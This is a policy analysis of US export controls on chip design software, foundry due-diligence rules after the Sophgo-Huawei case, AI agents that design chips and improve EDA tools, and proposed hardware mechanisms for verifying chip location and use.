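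Testing was the weak point. Verkor had too few simulation servers to test the whole model on more than 64 tokens of text, but users may enter tens of thousands. In a separate task, the agent designed an encryption circuit that reached 3.2 gigahertz with the ASAP7 kit, but only under typical conditions and not in the slower cases that a commercial designer also has to check.

Most later experiments kept a person in charge. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (October 2026), a human set the goals, proposed directions and decided when to stop. Models from OpenAI or Anthropic planned and reviewed the work, and a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family did much of the detailed implementation and analysis. The worker agents ran 115 simulations and 40 FPGA layouts, and tested the processor four times on a real circuit board. A Chinese company could therefore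 already do part of this work with a Chinese model, though the models that planned and reviewed it were American. By November, *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026) had described agents that improve an out-of-order core, a more complicated processor that carries out commands in whatever order is fastest.

Verkor's founders expect teams using such agents to tape out the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. But they sell the system, and the largest design they have shown is a small fraction of the size of a data-centre accelerator. Still, their results between December and April are a good reason not to treat that size as a limit.

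All these agents replaced engineers' work, not the design software. Each agent ran a program for synthesis, layout and timing, and because it tried more versions than people would have, it ran the program more often. The FPGA designs in *Design Conductor 2.0* went through Vivado, a commercial AMD product. If agents make it cheap to start a new chip, suppliers of design software may sell more licences.

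Agents could still make customers more willing to switch design software. Krishna and colleagues argue that an agent can make switching easier by operating the programs for engineers, who are reluctant to learn new ones. That would help an American company that wants a better price, but it would be even more useful to a Chinese company that has to move to Empyrean. The move would then depend mainly on how good Empyrean's programs are.

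### AI agents that write the design software

In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Yu and Ren (2026) tested whether AI agents can improve the design software itself. Both work at NVIDIA, and Yu is also at the University of Maryland. They chose ABC, the most widely used free program for logic synthesis. Their version has more than 1.2 million lines of code in over 4,000 files, while earlier experiments of this kind involved at most tens of thousands of lines.

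They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, to run several agents. One planned each round, and three rewrote separate parts of the program: the order of the optimisation steps, the simplification of logic, and the choice of gates from the foundry's library. After every change, the system compiled ABC, ran it on standard test circuits, and checked by mathematical proof that each circuit still did the same thing as before. It rejected any change that failed and kept those that made the circuits smaller or faster. People wrote a guide to ABC for the first round and then stepped in only if more than ten attempts in a row failed.

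The agents improved on the human-written version, which already included several recent research methods. The comparison was with free software, so it doesn't show how close the new ABC comes to Synopsys's synthesis program. *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to layout. Its system reads OpenROAD's code and the research literature, plans a change and then writes it.

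These experiments weaken one of the main arguments that design software takes decades to replace. Mentor Graphics lost its lead when it rewrote its programs and couldn't quickly restore years of small corrections. A company that can try thousands of changes automatically may find such corrections much faster, as long as it can tell which ones help.

An AI agent that modifies design software can check its changes to logic synthesis, because a free program can prove whether two circuits do the same thing. For placement, it can measure the length of the wires. But it can't check changes to timing analysis without measurements from the factory. If it changes a formula and the predicted delay of a long wire rises from 50 picoseconds to 54, no proof can show which number is right, because the delay depends on how the factory's metal behaves.

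AI should therefore help newcomers most with simulation, synthesis and layout, and least with the final checks that a foundry requires. This gives the large suppliers an advantage at TSMC, where they work with TSMC's engineers on each new process years before production. Their advantage is much smaller at SMIC, because SMIC has its own measurements, American companies can't freely work with it, and it has every reason to share its data with Chinese software companies. A Chinese substitute that works only for SMIC's 7-nanometre process would compete poorly on the world market, but it would be enough for most Chinese AI accelerators.

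AI agents could make a cut-off from design software much less effective. In the simple model of delay, a company that needs six years to replace its design software, and whose last finished chip stays competitive for three, loses three years. If agents cut the replacement time to three years, the company loses no time. Nobody has yet shown a reduction of this size for a complete set of tools, but a government that relies on design software as a chokepoint in the 2030s would have to assume that agents won't achieve one.

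### Synopsys, OpenAI and the Chinese laboratories

The established suppliers are developing AI agents themselves. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) cites design agents from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. On 30 September 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced that it would develop a specialised model, GPT-Synopsys, with OpenAI. Existing agents connect a general model to the design programs, whereas the two companies want to train GPT-Synopsys to use Synopsys's programs as an expert engineer would, from the circuit description to the finished layout.

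OpenAI will license Synopsys's software for this purpose. It will pay a subscription fee for the training, and the companies will share the revenue when customers use the model, according to *AI加速晶片開發* (林, 2026). Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, said the model's output must still pass the conventional checks in Synopsys's programs. Human engineers must also approve the result. Investors took the agreement as good news for Synopsys, whose shares rose by up to 7 percent.

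The terms suggest that the data from running the software are very valuable to an AI developer. A model learns to lay out circuits by trying many layouts and getting feedback on how each performs, and Synopsys's programs measure that performance in a way that foundries accept. OpenAI, which has its own chip and some of the world's best models, chose to pay for this instead of building a substitute. That is only one company's decision, made partly to reach customers quickly, but it suggests that AI has so far made the incumbents' software more useful.

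GPT-Synopsys will also be easier to withhold than ordinary design software. According to the full announcement, Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*, the model will run on computers provided by OpenAI, and customers will get computing power, the model and software licences as a bundle. A customer without a copy of the model can't keep using it after access is cut off. The companies promise to encrypt customers' designs and not to train the model on them, which should make chip designers more willing to hand their work to an outside service.

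Days later, Synopsys said it had begun to explore partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories to develop such tools for the Chinese market. IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), which summarises a Nikkei Asia report, attributes this to Ravi Subramanian, the company's chief product management officer. He expects chip companies to need designs in less than a year and says the number of chip projects keeps growing.

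This is a sensible way for Synopsys to keep its Chinese customers, but it has a serious drawback for a government that wants to preserve the chokepoint. If a Chinese laboratory trains a model with Synopsys's programs, the model will retain some of what it learned even after Synopsys withdraws the licences. The laboratory will also have produced a large collection of circuits with the programs' results for each, which is the data a Chinese software company needs to test its own product. A contract can forbid that use but is hard to enforce during a trade conflict.

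If the laboratory sends designs to computers that Synopsys controls, Synopsys can limit the results it returns and stop at any time, but a laboratory that runs the programs itself can record everything. A model trained on data for an older, unrestricted process would need retraining for SMIC's most advanced one. The December 2024 US rule on designing advanced chips for Chinese factories doesn't make clear whether it covers training a general design model.

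### Do restrictions speed up substitution?

Many critics of export controls say the controls help China by forcing it to develop its own technology. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that the controls led Chinese companies and researchers to invest in substitutes at an unprecedented pace, and won over some who had not been fully committed to replacing American technology. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reaches a similar conclusion.

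TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* describes an analysis by the investment bank Morgan Stanley that appeared in September 2026 and was first reported by the South China Morning Post. The bank examined 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market, a stock exchange for technology companies, between 2022 and 2026. It judged that about one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 had products addressing an area where China depends on foreign technology, compared with fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were closely connected to the chip industry. Using a broader definition, the bank found that the share of companies contributing to China's self-sufficiency rose from 41 to about 60 percent.

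The figures show where investors' money is going, but they don't fully support the headline. The analysis has no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these companies would have sold shares without the restrictions. The Chinese government has subsidised chip companies since long before the restrictions, and Chinese regulators influence which companies may list. A company that listed in 2026 may also have started years before the restrictions. Raising money also doesn't mean a company has a working product. The classification would count design software for circuit boards the same as software for 5-nanometre timing analysis.

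A better method compares companies that a restriction affected with similar ones that it didn't. Suppose companies' revenue grows by 5 percent after they are put on the Entity List, while that of similar unlisted companies grows by 20 percent. The estimated effect of listing is then a 15-percentage-point reduction in revenue growth, even though the listed companies grew. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) used this method with a large international database of company accounts and found that the Entity List significantly reduces a company's revenue, employment and assets.

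Their result doesn't refute the substitution argument, because a restriction can hurt the customer and help the customer's new supplier. But a chip designer with less revenue has less to spend on Chinese software, which the argument often leaves out. Companies that lose American suppliers also tend to do more research and apply for more patents. This supports the critics, though a patent doesn't show that a company can make software that a foundry will accept.

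National totals are even harder to interpret. In *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, Klement (2026) concludes that American restrictions failed to slow China, citing a European Commission study in which China's share of the world chip industry rose by 18 percent between 2017 and 2023. But that period begins before most of the restrictions, and the total includes many simple chips that the United States never tried to stop China from making.

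The argument is probably stronger for design software than for chipmaking machines. A Chinese equipment maker needs foreign lenses, lasers and valves, so controls that bring it customers can also deprive it of parts. A software company mainly needs engineers, computers and data from a foundry, and most of these are available in China. Randall expects restrictions to benefit Chinese software suppliers by bringing them more users, though he thinks a sudden and complete cut-off would be a catastrophe for Chinese chip designers.

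Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. Controls on design software cause delay only if customers actually lose access, but they create an incentive to develop substitutes as soon as customers fear losing it. The forty-day restriction in 2025 therefore served the United States poorly, because it created much of the incentive but hardly any delay.

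## Can a finished design be stopped at the foundry?

A company that designs an AI accelerator with pirated, Chinese or AI-written software still needs a factory to make the chip. The US government can use the foreign direct product rule to forbid TSMC and Samsung from manufacturing a particular customer's design, even though both are foreign companies.

### How American tools give authority over a Taiwanese chip

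A chip that TSMC makes for a Chinese customer never enters the United States and may contain no American parts, so the 25 percent test that worried Arm in 2019 would not cover it. The foreign direct product rule depends instead on how a chip is made. It can apply if engineers used certain American software or technology to design the chip, which makes the chip a "direct product" of that software or technology. It can also apply if an important machine in the factory is a direct product of American technology, in which case the rule can cover every chip the machine helps to make.

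Each version of the rule requires a licence only when there is both a link and a named target, such as a company or a class of chips. BIS made Huawei the target on 15 May 2020. That version covered designs that Huawei produced with certain American software, and chips that foreign factories made with American equipment from Huawei's designs.

For a Huawei phone chip, it worked as follows:

1. Huawei's engineers finish the layout and send it to TSMC.
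2. TSMC prints the circuits with Dutch lithography machines, but it also deposits, etches and inspects the layers with machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.
3. Those machines bring the chip under US export rules.
4. Because the design is Huawei's, TSMC needs a licence from BIS to send the chip from Taiwan to China.
5. If TSMC sends it anyway, BIS can fine TSMC or forbid American companies to supply it with machines, parts and software.

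TSMC accepted no new orders from Huawei after the announcement. BIS allowed 120 days for wafers already in production, and TSMC made its last deliveries by 14 September. Huawei had provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but TSMC's revenue still grew by about a quarter in 2020 because other customers wanted the capacity.

Under the May version, Huawei could still buy chips designed by another company, such as MediaTek in Taiwan. On 17 August BIS dropped the condition that the design be Huawei's, so a chip with either link needed a licence if Huawei was going to buy or use it.

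### Was it the software or the factory?

The 2020 restriction on Huawei's chips depended mainly on TSMC's use of American machines, and the link through American design software added little. If Huawei had designed its phone chip entirely with Chinese software, TSMC would still have needed a licence because of its machines. If Huawei had used American software but found an advanced factory without American machines, the software would have been enough in law to require a licence, but the factory's owner would have had much less to fear from ignoring the requirement.

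A foundry that uses American machines can still defy American export controls. SMIC's factories, like TSMC's, contain many of these machines, yet SMIC made Huawei's 7-nanometre chip of 2023. TSMC obeyed the controls because it needs new American machines and because its largest customers, including Apple and NVIDIA, are American. SMIC was already on the Entity List and had far less to lose.

The software link could become more useful if a foundry outside China replaced its American machines. BIS would still have jurisdiction over most of the chips made there, because most designers would still use software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens.

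The US government also relies on Taiwan to tolerate the orders it gives a Taiwanese company. In June 2026 Taiwan's government was considering its own export controls on AI chips for China, according to TechNews' *台灣研議管制銷往中國 AI 晶片出口！台積電 ADR 盤中一度重挫 4.96％* (2026). The plan was part of its negotiations with Washington and was meant to curb smuggling. Such controls would let Taiwanese officials investigate a suspicious chip order under their own law, but would probably anger Beijing.

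### Sophgo's order

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, opened Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC, which had officially stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had produced for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the Bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain. TSMC informed the US government and suspended deliveries to Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business with Huawei. The match doesn't show who passed the dies on to Huawei.

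In March 2025 Gregory Allen of CSIS, citing government officials, wrote that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million. Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, combines two such dies, so 2 million would be enough for a million processors, or about 750,000 if a quarter fail during packaging, as Allen assumed. Huawei also needed HBM stacks for each processor.

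Assuming, for illustration, 60 good dies per wafer, 2 million dies take about 33,000 wafers. All of the dies came from one design, which TSMC had accepted from a customer it should have refused. They gave Huawei a stock to use while SMIC improved its own production.

Sophgo was a plausible customer because it sold its own processors, including RISC-V server chips. TSMC also had the complete layout, which is the most detailed description of a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why a foundry may still not know what it is making. The customer's contract can prohibit the foundry from analysing the design file. Even with permission, it is hard to work out a chip's performance from the file. The customer may also have another company package the dies, so the foundry never sees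 the finished product.

Outsiders discovered the problem by examining a finished Huawei product, after TSMC had delivered the dies. A check this late can support a penalty, but it can't recover the chips. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

The US government first reacted with a letter that, according to Reuters, ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips at 7 nanometres or below from 11 November 2024. In January 2025 BIS added sixteen organisations, including Sophgo, to the Entity List and published new rules for foundries.

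### Every advanced chip is a suspect

Foundries previously had to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign and investigate whether it needed a licence. But BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have another company combine several in one package.

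The 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof by presuming that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip for data centres. Unless the foundry or the company that packages the chip can rebut this presumption, they must follow the licensing rules for AI chips, even if the chip is for a phone.

| Who vouches for the chip | What they must confirm |
|---|---|
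| An approved or authorised designer | Its performance is below the limits for restricted AI chips |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China | The package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors |
| An approved packaging company | The package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors |

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The published text doesn't specify a limit for 2028.

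BIS chose these tests because a foundry can check them. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it uses, and it can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the number that fit into a square millimetre. If the process fits 90 million and the die measures 300 square millimetres, the estimate is 27 billion, which is below the limit. Two such dies in one package would total 54 billion and exceed the limit. This method usually overestimates the count because few designs fill the silicon, so in borderline cases the foundry may count the transistors in the design file instead.

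The transistor count is only a proxy for performance, though. BIS measures performance by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the number of bits in each input. NVIDIA's H100, for example, scores about 16,000 (1,000 × 16). The rule restricts chips that score at least 4,800, and chips that score at least 1,600 if their score per square millimetre is 5.92 or more.

Some restricted chips could pass the transistor count. NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres and does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Half an A100 would have 27 billion transistors on 413 square millimetres. Its score would be about 2,500 (156 × 16), or 6.0 per square millimetre, just above the limit. The quick estimate would give about 37 billion transistors, so the foundry would have to count them in the design file, and the chip would then pass. Passing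 only rebuts the presumption that the chip is restricted, so it would still be restricted, but the foundry might not realise it.

The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's order. As a Chinese company, Sophgo couldn't have vouched for the chip. If TSMC had delivered bare dies for packaging in China, nobody on the US list could have confirmed the transistor count. TSMC would then have needed a licence even if it didn't know whom the design was for.

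### Whose word counts

The original list of approved designers has 33 companies. Most are large chip designers, such as NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and MediaTek, but the list also includes Boeing and the payments company Block. BIS and other US agencies examined each company's ownership, its record on export controls and its history of buying advanced chips. The list of approved packaging companies has 24 companies, including TSMC and Samsung. A company cannot join either list if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

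Smaller designers can be "authorised" without this review. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and neither they nor their parent company may be located in an embargoed country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which it reports to BIS every three months with the names and quantities of the chips it sold them. The foundry has to fill in a questionnaire about each of these customers, covering, for instance, whether the customer's business looks genuine, whether anyone is paying suspiciously much, and whether the final address belongs to a freight company. If the foundry answers "yes" to a warning question and has not resolved the concern, it must investigate further. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that these checks supplement a foundry's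 existing duties.

Authorised status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for approval to keep it, and would have lost it 180 days after applying unless BIS approved the company. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers.

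Unlike the transistor counts, this route has the weakness of accepting the designer's own data sheet. A front company in an allied country, with a hidden Chinese owner, could understate a chip's performance and have the foundry deliver it. The questionnaire and the quarterly reports make this riskier, but they depend on the foundry asking a paying customer awkward questions. The Cadence case showed that relying on a company to question its customers can fail badly. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House of Representatives called on the government to enforce the due diligence requirements.

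### What changed on 19 November 2026

Until November 2026 an unlisted Chinese designer could still have most ordinary chips made at TSMC. The designer couldn't certify the chips itself, but TSMC or an approved packaging company could confirm that they had fewer than 30 billion transistors. TechNews reported that in June senators from both parties had urged the Trump administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

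The new rule, which also covers remote access to AI chips in data centres, removes some of these ways to rebut the presumption. According to its summary, this change applies to designers in places where AI chips need a licence, and gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires foundries to check whether anyone from China or another embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

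According to the Korean newspaper ETNews (2026), designers can no longer rely on the foundry's or packaging company's count if they are located in China, Russia or another country of concern, or if their ultimate parent is headquartered there. The same applies to designers located in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. These designers can use only the first route, approved or authorised status. Morrison Foerster says more cautiously that the routes affected depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

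According to ETNews, the new rule is meant to stop a Chinese company from setting up a firm in South-East Asia to order an AI chip from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry in pieces that are each below the transistor limit. The 2025 rule already counted all the transistors in a package, but it couldn't prevent the firm from combining several finished packages in one machine. Under the new rule, the size of each piece no longer matters when the customer is such a firm.

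### A designer in Shanghai and one in the Netherlands

Two hypothetical companies both design car processors for TSMC's 7-nanometre process. The first is headquartered in Shanghai and isn't on the Entity List. Its chip has 12 billion transistors and no HBM, and an approved company in Taiwan packages it for delivery to China. The second is headquartered in the Netherlands, has no Chinese owner, and has agreed to the reporting requirements. Its chip has 36 billion transistors and no HBM. The chip performs 90 trillion 16-bit operations a second, giving it a score of 1,440, which is below the lowest limit. The Dutch company wants TSMC to send the chips to a factory in Malaysia, where AI chips now need a licence.

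| Way to rebut the presumption | Shanghai company | Dutch company |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's data sheet | Closed because of its headquarters | Open, because it is an authorised designer |
| Foundry's transistor count | Closed since 19 November 2026 | Open, but the chip is too large |
| Packaging company's transistor count | Closed since 19 November 2026 | Open, but the chip is too large |
| Result | TSMC needs a licence | TSMC needs no licence under this rule |

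On 18 November, TSMC could have delivered the chips if the Shanghai company's packaging partner had confirmed the count of 12 billion transistors. A day later, the same confirmation would no longer have allowed delivery. Ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore doesn't change this, because the ultimate parent is still in Shanghai.

The Dutch company can deliver a chip three times as large on the basis of its own data sheet. To keep doing so next year, it must apply for approval. If it applies on 31 December, its authorised status lasts until late June 2027, and after that its status depends on BIS's decision. It would lose that status at once if a Chinese company bought it. Ownership is sometimes less clear. With Imagination, for example, a foundry would have to decide whether the ultimate parent is Canyon Bridge or the Chinese state investor behind it.

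The Shanghai company's processor performs far below an AI accelerator, so BIS may well grant a licence, but TSMC still has to apply and wait. DIGITIMES reported on 20 November that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers they would pause deliveries of some processors while applying for licences.

Chinese designers of real AI chips have worse prospects. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences case by case for chips up to about the level of NVIDIA's H200, but only for exports from the United States to China and Macau (Federal Register, 2026). An accelerator that a Chinese company designs and has made in Taiwan doesn't qualify. BIS also still presumes it will refuse licences for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. So a Chinese internet company may have a better chance of buying an American AI chip than of having TSMC make its own, which fits a policy aimed at Chinese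 chip design as much as at Chinese computing power.

### When the foundry is Chinese

The foundry rule restricts chip design without restricting design software. TSMC needs a licence for the chip whether an engineer in Shanghai designed it with Synopsys software, a cracked copy of it, Empyrean software or an AI agent. BIS also has to supervise only a few foundries instead of thousands of software customers. For designs that need TSMC or Samsung, the rule therefore achieves most of what a ban on design software would, and it takes effect at the next chip delivery rather than when a software licence key expires.

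The rule also stops many designs that have nothing to do with AI. TSMC introduced its 16-nanometre process around 2015, and companies now use such processes to make chips for cars, phones and network equipment. BIS presumes that all these chips are AI accelerators when the designer is Chinese, so it doesn't have to trust a customer's description, but it has to process many applications for harmless chips. If BIS is slow, foundries lose legitimate business and Chinese customers look for a supplier that doesn't need American permission.

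For many of them that supplier will be SMIC. The presumption can still legally apply, since it also covers transfers within a country and SMIC uses American machines, but SMIC won't ask BIS for permission to deliver a chip within Shanghai. The US government can hinder SMIC by withholding machines, but it can't inspect the orders SMIC receives.

Moving to SMIC still delays the designer, who needs a new layout and new hard cores and has to join a long queue. The new customers also compete with Chinese AI companies for capacity at the same factory. Suppose, for illustration, that they take 5,000 wafers a month that would otherwise have gone to AI accelerators, at 60 dies per wafer. China then makes 300,000 fewer AI dies a month, even though the rule stopped only processors for cars and phones. The Chinese government can avoid this by telling SMIC to serve AI companies first, but then the other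 designers have to wait.

The effect may reverse over several years, because SMIC benefits from the new orders as it did from Huawei's. At 7 nanometres, the foundry rule reduces and delays the supply of Chinese AI chips, but it can't stop a determined designer. At 3 or 2 nanometres, no Chinese foundry can make the chip in quantity, so a Chinese company with a finished design needs a US licence to have it made in quantity elsewhere.

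## Could licensed blocks and design software carry verification rules into chips?

A government that withholds a circuit block or a design program learns nothing about the chips a customer designs without it. It could instead supply the block or program on a condition, such as that every AI accelerator designed with it contains a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function that reports the chip's location, proves what it is running or limits its use. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains why evidence of how a chip is used would have to come from the chip itself. A forbidden calculation leaves no physical trace in a data centre, whereas nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium.

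### What a chip needs to prove anything

The central block is a root of trust, a small processor separate from the rest of the chip. The factory fixes its first program permanently in the silicon. When the chip powers up, this program computes a fingerprint of the next one, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and starts that program only if the manufacturer has signed the fingerprint. Each program then checks the next in the same way, a process called secure boot. The chip also holds a secret key that its encryption circuits can use but its software can't read. Tamper sensors detect abnormal voltages, temperatures or light, so that the chip can erase the key if someone opens it.

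An auditor can then check the chip remotely through a procedure called attestation. The auditor's computer sends a random number, and the root of trust signs it with the secret key, together with the fingerprints of the programs it has started. The auditor compares the signature with the manufacturer's records. The random number shows that the answer is new and not a recording.

Timing a chip's signed reply shows roughly where the chip is. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the reply after 4 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Even at the full speed of light the limit would be 600 kilometres, which rules out China. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. This works only if the key is safe, because someone who extracts it can install it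 in an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which answers while the chip works in Shenzhen.

*Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) distinguishes this delay-based method from two others, which rely on the chip's own report or on the structure of the network. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The method can't tell neighbouring data centres apart or show who is renting the chip, but it is cheap. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimate that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. That is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

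### What exists and what is proposed

Several proposals would do more than locate a chip. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Aarne, Fist and Withers argued that security features already common in commercial chips could help enforce export rules. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* draws on this work to suggest that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down a chip in a restricted place.

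A working paper from the research organisation RAND, also from 2024, described two more specific mechanisms. With offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid signed permit. If each permit covered, say, 1,000 hours, a smuggled chip would stop after about six weeks of continuous use. With a "fixed set", a chip exchanges data at full speed only with a particular group of other chips, so a buyer can't combine thousands of small systems into a cluster for training a large model.

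*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes a mechanism whose rules governments could change later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the parts. A "guarantee processor" checks the accelerator's work against the agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. In one version, data can enter or leave the accelerator only through the guarantee processor. If countries agreed to limit the size of training runs, for example, the guarantee processor could count the accelerator's calculations and stop passing data at the limit. Designers could build these parts into a new accelerator or fit them around an existing one.

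| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Secure boot and attestation | In commercial use |
| Identity and location reports for audits (NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence) | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs |
| Location by timed reply | Demonstrated on NVIDIA's H100 |
| Offline licensing, fixed set | Proposed for AI accelerators |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Proposed, with design studies |

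The mechanisms in use can identify or locate a chip, while those that would limit what its owner does with it are still proposals. The proposed mechanisms also need much stronger protection, because the owner of a data centre has physical access to the chips, may have a laboratory and has years to try to defeat them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that mechanisms on the chip would reveal the most about its computations, but face "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges".

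### A standard security block

Suppliers of circuit blocks could offer a root of trust with the verification functions built in. The company designing the accelerator would add the block to its chip the same way it adds a memory interface. Independent laboratories would test the block, and buyers or auditors would query the finished chip.

Two open designs show that companies will adopt a block that anyone may inspect. One is OpenTitan, which Google and its partners spent seven years developing and the non-profit lowRISC maintains. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the first OpenTitan chip, that Chromebooks on sale contain it, and that Google planned to use it in its data centres later that year. Outsiders have tested the silicon as well as the code. According to *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, by the German institute Fraunhofer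 AISEC, the institute's laboratory is working with Google and lowRISC to find vulnerabilities and ways to harden the chip.

Caliptra is a security block that goes inside a processor, an accelerator or a storage controller, whereas OpenTitan's first product is a separate chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra, so the two leading designers of AI accelerators already help govern a shared security block. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by the industry group that hosts the project, explains that anyone may use the design and that the four founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote.

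The block is small. The complete version has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62 percent of them for encryption and key handling, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog (Bryankel, 2025). At four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, or 0.002 percent of the 320 billion in AMD's MI455X accelerator.

Large customers can get such a block widely adopted without a law. In *Caliptra*, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require the block in all computing, networking and storage chips for their data centres. ABI Research reports in *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* that cloud companies increasingly use it. Security law may also encourage adoption. lowRISC argues that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act in effect calls for roots of trust in connected products, though lowRISC has an obvious interest in that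 reading.

But Caliptra and OpenTitan protect a chip's owner from attackers, while a mechanism for governments has to work against the owner. OpenTitan lets a new owner take over the chip and control its updates. A government that relied on the chip's location reports would need at least one key that the owner couldn't replace. So the success of these blocks doesn't show that customers would accept a block that restricts them.

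A designer can also leave the block out, or include it without connecting it to anything important. Attestation would show that the block is present and running approved software, but not that the accelerator's arithmetic circuits depend on it.

### A term in the licence

A supplier could make the block compulsory through its contracts. The licence for a fast memory interface might permit its use only in accelerators whose root of trust responds to location requests. Synopsys, Cadence or Arm would write the term and check compliance through audits.

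No supplier of circuit blocks or design software has announced a licence term that sets verification rules for chips. The nearest example is in the sale of finished chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in Southeast Asia must reportedly join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. NVIDIA can insist on this because its customers want the next generation of chips.

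Design suppliers have a weaker position and less reason to try. If Synopsys alone imposed the term, customers could move some of their work to Cadence, and if the two companies privately agreed to impose it, they might break antitrust law. A government could solve this by making the term a condition of an export licence. As an incentive, it could also let foreign designers who include the block get design software without a separate application.

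A designer that wants to avoid the term can buy from another supplier, develop its own interface, or sign the licence and ignore it. The supplier could then refuse to issue the next software key, but that wouldn't stop production of a finished design. A supplier may not look closely at a customer that pays well, as the Cadence case showed.

### A check before tape-out

Design software could look for the mechanism automatically. In the small multiplying circuit used earlier, an engineer would add a signal called `allowed`, which the security block controls:

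```
always_ff @(posedge clock)
  if (reset)        total <= 0;
  else if (allowed) total <= total + a * b;
```

Formal verification software could prove that the total never changes while `allowed` is off, except at a reset, and that the signal comes from the security block and isn't permanently on. The usual programs would then show that the gates match the code and that the layout matches the gates. So existing types of software could connect a rule in the text to the shapes the foundry prints.

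Suppliers of design software would write the check, and designers would run it. To stop a designer from checking one version and sending another to the foundry, the software could sign a fingerprint of the layout it approved. The foundry would compute the fingerprint of the file it received and reject the file if the two didn't match, without having to analyse the design.

This is the least developed of the three routes. Caliptra's releases already go through automated checks, and outside companies carry out formal verification. But these checks test only the security block, and nobody has shown a comparable check for a whole accelerator. The design software would have to identify every circuit that does AI arithmetic, including multipliers that a designer has labelled as part of a network controller. A designer could also forge the signature with a cracked copy of the software unless the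 foundry ran the check itself, and SMIC would have no reason to ask for the signature.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has focused on finished chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced it in the House. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers.

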